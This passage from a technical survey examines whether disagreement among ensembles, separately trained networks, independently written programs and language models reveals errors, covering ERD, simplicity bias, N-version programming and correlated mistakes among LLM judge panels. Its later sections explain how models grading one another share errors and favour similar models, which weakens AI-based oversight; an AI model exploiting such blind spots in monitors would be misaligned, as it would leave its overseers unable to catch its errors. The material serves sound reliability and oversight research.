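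A likely reason is that all the nearby networks use the glasses too. As Madras and colleagues acknowledge, a local ensemble cannot replace separately trained networks, which may end up in other low-loss regions. A local ensemble is best suited to auditing a network that is impractical to retrain.

### Ensembles that disagree only on new inputs

Separately trained networks may also agree too often on unfamiliar inputs. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) train ensemble members to disagree, using unlabelled data collected after deployment. Their example is a hospital that checks each week's X-rays for a new disease without knowing which images show known conditions and which show new ones.

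The ERD method starts from the network the hospital already uses. It makes several copies and trains each on the whole unlabelled set, with a different class as the false label for every input. One copy might be trained to label all the new X-rays as pneumonia, and another to label them all as a collapsed lung. Each copy also keeps training on the original, correctly labelled data. Training stops when accuracy on held-out ID data is highest.

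Stopping training early keeps the copies' disagreement mostly to unfamiliar images. A familiar X-ray with a false label resembles many training images with the correct label, so a network takes a long time to learn the false one. An X-ray of a new disease has no such similar images, so the network learns its false label quickly. In an experiment where the digits 0 to 4 were familiar and 5 to 9 were new, accuracy on held-out familiar digits began to fall after seven passes through the data. At that point the copies still agreed on most familiar digits but gave different answers for the new ones.

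The score for an input is the average distance between the predictions of each pair of copies. For copies i and j, the distance is

**½ Σₖ |pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k)|**

The disagreement score is 0 if the models' predictions are identical and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. The table compares ERD's AUROC with that of three alternatives. The Gram method checks one network's internal features for unusual patterns, and the classifier is trained to distinguish the unlabelled set from the training data.

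| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Gram method | Classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Half of CIFAR-10's classes | The other half | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other half | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

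In the first two rows, the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training data and can be detected almost perfectly from a single network's features. In the other rows, the unfamiliar images are new classes from the same source as the training data, and the ordinary ensemble beats the Gram method, while ERD beats both. ERD used three small networks, and the ordinary ensemble used five. On a set of medical images, ERD raised the average AUROC from 0.85 for the best earlier method to 0.91.

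An AUROC of 0.89 still means many false flags. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of images from the new CIFAR-10 classes, ERD would also flag 43% of the familiar images, and the ordinary ensemble would flag 61%.

Țifrea and colleagues also tested whether disagreement is a better score than predictive entropy. It was slightly worse for ordinary ensembles, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.87, but much better for ERD, at 0.94 against 0.77. Disagreement is therefore the better score when training has made the members differ on unfamiliar inputs, while predictive entropy is at least as good for ordinary re-seeded networks.

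ERD needs several examples of whatever is new. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled images came from new classes. ERD also can't run until a batch of data has been collected, so it is better suited to a weekly search for a new disease than to an immediate decision about a single strange scan.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues argue that disagreement adds little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty. They agree that ensemble members differ more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the members are also individually less sure on shifted images. When the researchers compared ordinary and shifted images on which the average member was equally unsure, the variance among members was nearly the same. This held for ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

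If that is right, the rise in disagreement after a shift mostly repeats information already in the individual networks' uncertainty. There is also less reason to interpret mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which should be higher on unfamiliar images even when the networks are individually just as uncertain.

Their other evidence concerns the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Averaging an ensemble's predictions improves this score over that of the average member by exactly the variance among the members. In the third scan above, the improvement is 0.43 whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Abe and colleagues compared an average of four networks with one larger network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same images. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81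 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Ovadia and colleagues had earlier doubled the number of filters in a single network and found that neither its accuracy nor its calibration improved under medium or strong shifts. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding, though the two seem to conflict, because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance, and not every larger network will. They say that training such a network is not always straightforward.

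Their results also do not show how disagreement behaves on new classes, because the shifted photos they used belonged to the same classes as the training data. The results do not cover members trained to disagree, as in ERD, either. For re-seeded networks and changes in image quality or source, though, a developer should check that an ensemble's score beats one good network's confidence before adopting the ensemble.

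### Why members may agree far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning question the assumption that models that fit the same data must disagree on other inputs. They study Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions from every setting of the weights, with more emphasis on settings that fit the data and that a prior (a starting assumption) favours. Researchers often treat an ensemble as a rough substitute for this average.

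Their simplest counterexample has only two possible rules, which give different answers for every input. Once the training data rule one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs unlike anything in the data. Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which rules the prior allows, which a neural network's architecture helps determine.

Gaussian processes, which very wide networks resemble, make this dependence precise. A Gaussian process uses a kernel to specify how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With the common RBF kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation is exp(−r²/2) for inputs a distance r apart. One exact observation reduces the variance at distance r from 1 to 1 − exp(−r²). The remaining variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1, and almost 1 at 3, so uncertainty grows away from the data. The kernel of a standard ReLU network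 depends on the length of the inputs and the angle between them, not directly on their distance. D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty from such common architectures did not reflect where the data lay, either in the infinite-width limit or in networks of ordinary size.

Some less common networks, including those with cosine activations, behave more like the RBF kernel. But there is a trade-off between generalising and flagging unfamiliar inputs, because a prior that helps a network generalise does so by making it more certain beyond its training data. The argument implies that success on one architecture and dataset is weak evidence of success on another, which is consistent with the experiments in which ensembles detect unfamiliar images.

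### Collapse in very large models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, finds that models disagree less as they grow, even though larger models can represent more rules. The paper calls this an "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and proposes that a large network acts like an average of many smaller ones inside it. Separate large networks would then give similar answers for the same reason that separate large ensembles do.

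Suppose small models' probabilities for a class have a standard deviation of 0.2. If each large model behaves like an average of 100 independent small ones, the standard deviation among large models is 0.02. The small models inside each large one still differ, but comparing the large models doesn't show this. Kirsch demonstrated this drop in disagreement in ensembles of ensembles and found similar behaviour in wider networks, from simple ones to ResNets and vision transformers. Splitting a large network into varied sub-models recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

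A team therefore cannot reuse a disagreement threshold from small models on large ones. Resetting the threshold on in-distribution data corrects for a general fall in disagreement, but not for a larger fall on unfamiliar inputs. The team can only detect that larger fall by testing the new models on inputs it knows to be unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is unfamiliar if it would be rare or absent in the training data, but whether the answer is wrong also depends on the model. If an input belongs to a class the model has never seen, every answer the model can give is wrong, so detecting unfamiliarity also detects error. Otherwise, a model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one wrongly. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* gives the example of networks built so that moving an object within an image doesn't change the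 answer. For these networks, a photo with the object in an unusual place is unfamiliar but harmless. Conversely, McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs made many errors on familiar sentence pairs.

Suppose a model errs on 45 of 900 familiar inputs and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 100 unfamiliar inputs but catch only 20 of the 65 errors. The other 80 flags would send correct answers for review.

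Mutual information is a sensible score for finding new kinds of input to label, because it is meant to exclude ambiguity. Predictive entropy is a more natural score for catching errors, since ambiguous inputs also produce mistakes. A team can evaluate an error flag by measuring accuracy on the inputs it leaves unflagged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did this on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every answer to a letter as wrong. Accuracy with dropout was low even among the most confident predictions, while deep ensembles did much better.

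### Disagreement among language models

Language models answer in free text, so two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. One common check is to sample several answers to the same question from one model and compare their meanings. If seven of ten answers give one date and three give another, a person should probably verify the date.

Sampling one model repeatedly measures only that model's uncertainty, which corresponds to the average member entropy in the earlier formula. Suppose one model always answers 1912 and another always answers 1915 to the same question. Repeated sampling from either model would not flag the input, but comparing the two would show that at least one is wrong. Comparing models can still miss errors, because models often make the same mistakes.

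In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used agreement among three models to predict which answers were correct. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The questions covered school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Kallem converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how close the vectors were. A separate network combined these similarities with other clues, such as each model's stated confidence and past accuracy, to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

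Choosing the answer with the highest estimated probability raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the best single model, or about 37 of the 800 test questions. It beat a majority vote by 8.1 points, so the majority vote was 3.5 points worse than the best model. This can happen when two weaker models outvote a stronger one. Measures of agreement in meaning were the most useful signals, but only after the network had learned how much to weight them.

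The estimated probabilities were also more accurate than the alternatives by the Brier score. A team could use them to flag possible errors, sending a question to a person whenever no answer reaches, say, 80%. However, the network was trained on about 3,200 labelled questions from the same four benchmarks as the test, so its estimates may be less accurate on other kinds of question.

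## Why independently trained models learn the same wrong rule

Networks trained from different seeds usually share the same data, architecture and loss. If one rule that fits the data is much easier to learn than the others, they will probably all learn it, whether or not it is correct. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. It may help networks generalise on in-distribution data, but it can make separately trained networks fail in the same way after a shift.

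### When an ensemble helps and when it doesn't

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built two-class datasets from features whose simplicity they controlled. A feature is simpler when fewer cuts along the number line are needed to separate the classes. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one cut. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the line, so five regions need four cuts and seven need six.

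In one dataset, each of the 50 features was a five-region slab that predicted the label perfectly. The training set was small, so a single network was only about 75% accurate on new data. No feature was simpler than the others, and networks with different seeds relied on different ones. Combining five networks raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten raised it by about 20.

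Another dataset had one noisy linear feature and many seven-region slab features that predicted the label perfectly. The linear feature carried no information for half of the examples, so a classifier that used only this feature could be at most 75% accurate. Every network still relied on it. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because their members misclassified the same inputs. Two networks with identical errors on a two-class task never disagree, so an error estimate based on their disagreement would be near zero instead of 25%, even without a shift.

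The networks could learn slabs. In a separate experiment, the linear feature was uninformative for only 10% of examples, so a classifier that relies on it can reach at most 95% accuracy. Networks of six sizes reached about 95%, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Without the linear feature, the same training set was large enough for them to reach 100% using the slabs.

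Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photo. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. They trained four common image networks with different architectures. Shuffling the digits reduced all four to roughly chance accuracy, while shuffling the photos had no effect. Yet one of these architectures was 95.4% accurate when trained on the photos alone. All four would classify a zero joined to a truck by its digit, so they would agree.

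### Which features networks rely on

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these features no longer all predicted the same label, to see which feature each network had used. A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each trained with ten seeds, all relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer did no better than chance when shape, size or orientation determined the correct label, while the ResNet made some use of those features. On photos of faces, all three relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age.

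In a later experiment with more seeds, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*). Without an objective that rewarded diversity, all 100 relied mainly on colour in the first dataset, ethnicity in the second and pale skin in the third. If 3% of such runs used another feature, a set of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Training a few more seeds is therefore unlikely to reveal another rule on data like these.

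One explanation is that colour takes less machinery to learn. In the 2021 experiments, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could fit the labels for each feature with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking largely matches the networks' preferences. Scimeca and colleagues cite theory in which the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about

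**2^(−a·K(f) + b)**

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves this upper limit. Simple rules can therefore occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones.

Their retraining experiments support this account. When they moved a colour-based network's weights a long way and retrained it, it still used colour. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour more often the further their weights were moved before retraining. Fort and colleagues found that separate runs settle in different low-loss regions, but networks in many of those regions may use the same rule.

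Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result for networks with one very wide hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They assume that one feature separates the classes with a single cut, that the others need more complicated boundaries, and that the features are independent within each class. Under some further technical conditions, if training converges, the network uses only the simple feature, however many others predict the label. The final function is the same for every random seed, so two such networks would agree on every input.

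Along with simplicity, how easily a network can extract a feature from the input helps explain which rule it learns. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this the feature's availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. They gave networks one feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable one that they made more available by increasing its scale. When the increase was large enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature than on the other. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer introduced it and additional layers increased it.

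In images, a larger object is more available, meaning that a network can detect it more easily. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. They suggest that this may be why networks often use the background of a photo instead of the object in front of it.

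### Changing the architecture

Networks don't have to prefer simple features. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed a network's preference by changing its activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. Their images each joined a handwritten digit to a photo and belonged to one of ten classes. A network with the standard ReLU activation relied on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photo indicated the class. They then used an algorithm to design two activation functions, one that made the network rely more on the photos and one that made it rely more on the digits.

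Shah and colleagues had found no difference among four standard activation functions, so mixing standard architectures may not produce different rules. The algorithm used validation images in which only the digit or only the photo was informative, which means the researchers already knew which features to separate. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't use this method to look for alternatives. Even with the new activation functions, networks trained for long enough returned to relying mainly on simple features.

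### A worked case: colour and shape

Suppose half the training images show a red circle and half show a blue square. The label is the shape, but every model learns to predict it from colour. Each model misreads the colour of a random 0.5% of images, independently of the other models, so its in-distribution accuracy is 99.5%. Two models agree when both read the colour correctly or both misread it, which happens on 0.995² + 0.005², or 99.0%, of images.

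After the shift, all the circles are blue and all the squares are red. The models classify by colour as reliably as before, so their accuracy falls to 0.5%, but two models still agree on 99.0% of images.

| Measurement | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Disagreement rate of a pair | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy estimated from disagreement | 99.0% | 99.0% |
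| Accuracy estimated from the agreement line | – | 99.5% |
| Ensemble entropy on a typical image | 0.045 bits | 0.045 bits |

To fit an agreement line, the developer adds earlier checkpoints that misread 2%, 5% and 10% of colours. Every pair agrees as often after the shift as before it, so all the points lie on the diagonal, with an R² of 1. Both versions of ALine therefore estimate that the accuracies are unchanged at 99.5%, 98%, 95% and 90%, when they have actually fallen to 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The actual accuracies before and after the shift also lie on a perfect line after the probit transform, but its slope is −1 instead of 1. An agreement line on the diagonal can mean that the models are too similar, but a harmless shift would produce the same line.

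Suppose each of five models gives a probability of 99.5% to the class it predicts. All five read the colour correctly on about 97.5% of images, and on those images the entropy of their average prediction is 0.045 bits out of a possible 1. This share is the same after the shift, so an entropy threshold set on in-distribution data flags no more images than before. Confidence-based estimators such as ATC also estimate accuracy at about 99.5%, so comparing them with ALine would not reveal the error.

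A smaller shift would be just as hard to detect. If only 20% of the images had reversed colours, accuracy would be 79.7%, and the other values in the table would not change.

The images have clearly changed, since the training set had no blue circles. A classifier trained to tell new images from old ones could detect the change but not whether it was harmful. Shah and colleagues warn that simplicity bias may cause methods that look for shifts in a model's outputs to fail. A critic could still expose the problem if the network's features record shape.

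### Programs written by different people

Engineers faced the same problem before deep learning. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or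 more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one of the two possible arrangements. Some shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

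Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, and that calculations that assume independence can overstate reliability. They did not conclude that using several versions never helps.

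### Why varying difficulty is enough

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

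**P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))**

The first term on the right is the probability of a joint failure if failures are independent. The variance is how much the actual probability exceeds that, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, except possibly for a set of inputs with probability zero.

The same formula applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the share of training runs that get x wrong. With two classes, the expected disagreement rate between two runs is 2 × (E[θ(X)] − E[θ(X)²]). The average error rate is 10% in every row of this table.

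| Which inputs the runs get wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each input is wrong in 10% of runs | 1% | 18% |
| A fifth of inputs are wrong in half of runs, the rest in none | 5% | 10% |
| A tenth of inputs are wrong in every run, the rest in none | 10% | 0% |

The seeds are independent in all three rows, but disagreement equals error only in the second. In the third, all the runs make the same errors, so they never disagree.

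In the colour example, θ is 0.5% on the original images and 99.5% on the reversed ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average error rate is 50%. Two models with independent errors would both be wrong on 25% of the batch, but two colour models are both wrong on 49.5%.

Majority voting raises the failure rate on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 64.8% of the time, and larger groups fail more often. Even much weaker overlap can increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input makes more than 10% of programs fail, and an average program fails on one input in 5,000. Reducing failures to below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but takes 17 with the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model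 to debugging, which makes programs more reliable but may also make their failures overlap more.

AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

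Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been less than one. The benefit varied widely, since the vote never failed for 68% of the possible groups of three.

Using different models recovers some of the benefit that voting loses when programs fail on the same problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models gave 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, compared with less than 30% when all five came from one model.

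### When disagreement survives

Disagreement can still reveal a shift if several rules are about equally easy to learn, because different runs then learn different ones. If a run learns rule j with probability pⱼ, two runs learn different rules with probability

**1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²**

If half the runs in the colour example learned shape, half of all pairs would disagree on nearly every reversed image. If only 3% learned shape, about 6% of pairs would, and 86% of five-model sets would contain no model that learned shape.

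McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs differed widely on sentences that swap subject and object, but all did badly on passives. Removing a shortcut doesn't necessarily make runs more varied. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a clue, size became the dominant feature.

A developer who suspects a shortcut can check in advance whether training runs are likely to share it. This requires labels for both the shortcut and the intended feature. The developer finds the smallest network of the planned architecture that can learn each one. If the shortcut needs far fewer parameters, as colour did relative to shape, most runs will probably learn it, and their agreement will be poor evidence that they are right.

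## Measuring shared errors and what agreement is then worth

Models that have all learned the same wrong rule can agree on wrong answers, and labels can reveal these errors. A developer who labels a few hundred inputs can estimate b, the share of inputs on which two models are both wrong, and s, the share on which they give the same wrong answer. The developer can then work out how often an agreed answer is wrong.

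The labels must come from the kind of data where the developer wants to rely on agreement. Two of the colour models were both wrong on about one in 40,000 in-distribution images, but on 99% of the reversed images.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose three models each answer ten questions with four options, and each gets six right.

| Question | Correct answer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
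| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | C | D | D | A |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | D | C | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | C |
| 7–10 | – | right | right | right |

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, or s/b. X and Y are both wrong on questions 1 to 3 and give the same answer to two of them, so their score is 67%. X and Z score 33%, the rate expected from random choices among three wrong options.

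Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for accuracy. Let o be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c the share expected if their errors were independent. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and

**Error consistency = (o − c) / (1 − c)**

A score of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. Every pair in the table has o = 0.8 and c = 0.52, so each scores 0.28/0.48, or 0.58.

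That score ignores whether the wrong answers match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. It has the same form as error consistency, but o is now the average over inputs of Σₖ p₁(k)p₂(k), where p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the probabilities the two models give option k. If q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and there are K options, then

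**c = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(K − 1)**

If each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer, X and Y have o = 0.7 and c = 0.41, for a CAPA of 0.49. X and Z score 0.32 because they share fewer wrong answers. When there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA equals error consistency.

The fourth measure covers a whole set of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took it from survey statistics, where it corrects for people in a sample who resemble one another. If M models have an average pairwise error correlation of ρ, then

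**Effective votes = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)**

For equally accurate models, error correlation equals error consistency. The three models in the table are therefore worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.58) ≈ 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.58 ≈ 1.7.

Correcting for accuracy can hide the fact that two models share a rule. On reversed images alone, two colour models have an error consistency of zero, because their few correct answers come from independent misreadings. On an equal mix of original and reversed images, their error consistency is 0.98. Developers should therefore look at b and s as well as the corrected scores.

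Ten questions are far too few in practice. If two models are both wrong on the same 10% of inputs, 300 labeled inputs will include about 30 of these joint errors. If the models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would extend about 18 percentage points either way.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

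| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In another test, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs. People rated 450 of these pairs, and compared with their ratings, the models' ratings tended to be too high or too low on the same pairs.

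More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7, and a shared architecture 8.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

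This similarity affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 others. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers that match their own.

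### Panels of judges

Developers often use a panel of language models to grade outputs, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of sentence-comparison questions. On the 1,000 MNLI questions, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if the judges' errors had been independent given each question's difficulty.

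All nine judges agreed on 319 of these questions and were right on 290 (91%). They gave the same wrong answer on the other 29, so an alarm based on disagreement would have missed all of those errors.

The table compares this panel with two others. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied seven models on general multiple-choice questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen on 305 legal ones.

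| Study | Models | Best single model | Majority or plurality vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 | 95.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |

When models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues blame these shared errors for the vote's poor result. Another cause is that the vote gave equal weight to models with accuracies as low as 57.7%. The vote was still about ten points more accurate than the average model, which scored 74.6%. But a majority vote of fifteen models with that average accuracy and independent errors would be correct about 98% of the time, so shared errors did lower the vote's accuracy a lot.

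Stronger judges can be worth fewer independent votes when their errors are more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested five small open models, each with two prompts, on 1,133 pairs of responses. The errors of these ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate on a smaller set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

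Treating such votes as independent can also make one system look better than another on weak evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs from one category of questions. They found a significant difference in 79% of the samples with a test that counted every judge's vote separately, but in only 52% with a test that counted each pair once.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

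Models may fail together because some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They may also appear to fail together because the answer key is wrong, in which case good models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. Shared mistakes on hard questions make agreement weaker evidence of correctness, since disagreement cannot reveal them, whereas errors in the key make agreement look like weaker evidence than it is.

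Faulty answer keys could also explain part of why similarity rises with accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and both models in a pair always give the true answer to these, so each question counts as a matching error. Two weak models also make 150 real joint errors and give the same answer on 50 of them, so they agree on 70 of 170 measured joint errors, or 41%. Two strong models make 15 real joint errors and match on 5, so they agree on 25 of 35, or 71%. Both pairs match on one third of their real joint errors.

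*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. But all 37 models failed the same 160 questions, and Bradley considers flawed questions exceptional. Such flaws therefore seem to explain the most extreme agreement better than they explain the general pattern of shared errors.

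Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for their ten small judges, which raised the error correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. This is weaker evidence against faulty labels as the cause of shared errors among the leading judges, whose error rate was about 8%. Their error correlation of 0.56 means that two of them were both wrong on about 5% of pairs, so faulty labels on 4% of pairs could account for most of the overlap.

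Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. Kohli grouped the MNLI questions by how much 100 people had disagreed about each, and this explained 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. Finer groups explained 13–34% across the three datasets. These figures could be too low, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

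Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among leading judges on their main dataset. However, they measured difficulty by the small judges' results, and the small judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading judges' errors. The adjustment could therefore have explained little of the leading judges' errors.

The quickest way to check an answer key is to reread every question on which all the models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. There are usually few such questions, and correcting any errors they reveal in the key can considerably change the measured value of agreement.

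### When every model fails at once

Pairwise error correlations don't determine how errors overlap across three or more models. In the table of ten questions, all three models fail together on three questions and each fails alone on one, so a majority vote is right on seven. Suppose instead that all three fail on two questions, each pair fails together on one more, and all three are right on the other five. Each model is still 60% accurate, and every pair still has an error correlation of 0.58. But if the models in each failing pair give the same wrong answer, the vote is right on only five questions.

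The effective number of votes is 1.4 in both cases, so it cannot predict the accuracy of a vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes the related point that adding another check to a panel can change the outcome only when the existing vote is close, and an average correlation does not show whether it is.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) therefore measures β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by trying to pick the best model for each question, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. For the three models above, this ceiling is 70% in the first case and 80% in the second.

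Chen found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so the joint failure rate β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. With so few joint failures, a few faulty answer keys would change the estimate noticeably. Joint failure was more common on programming tasks (7.9%) and on graduate science questions without answer options (12.7%).

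A high ceiling may not be reachable in practice. For 15 of the models on a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best single model was 92.3% accurate and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of learning which model to trust for each question. The best of them closed 9% of the gap, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### The shared-error floor

Comparing models' answers can reveal an error even when every model is wrong, provided their answers differ. It can't catch errors where all the models give the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calls the rate of these errors the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from average accuracy a, average error correlation ρ, and s, which here means the probability that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer.

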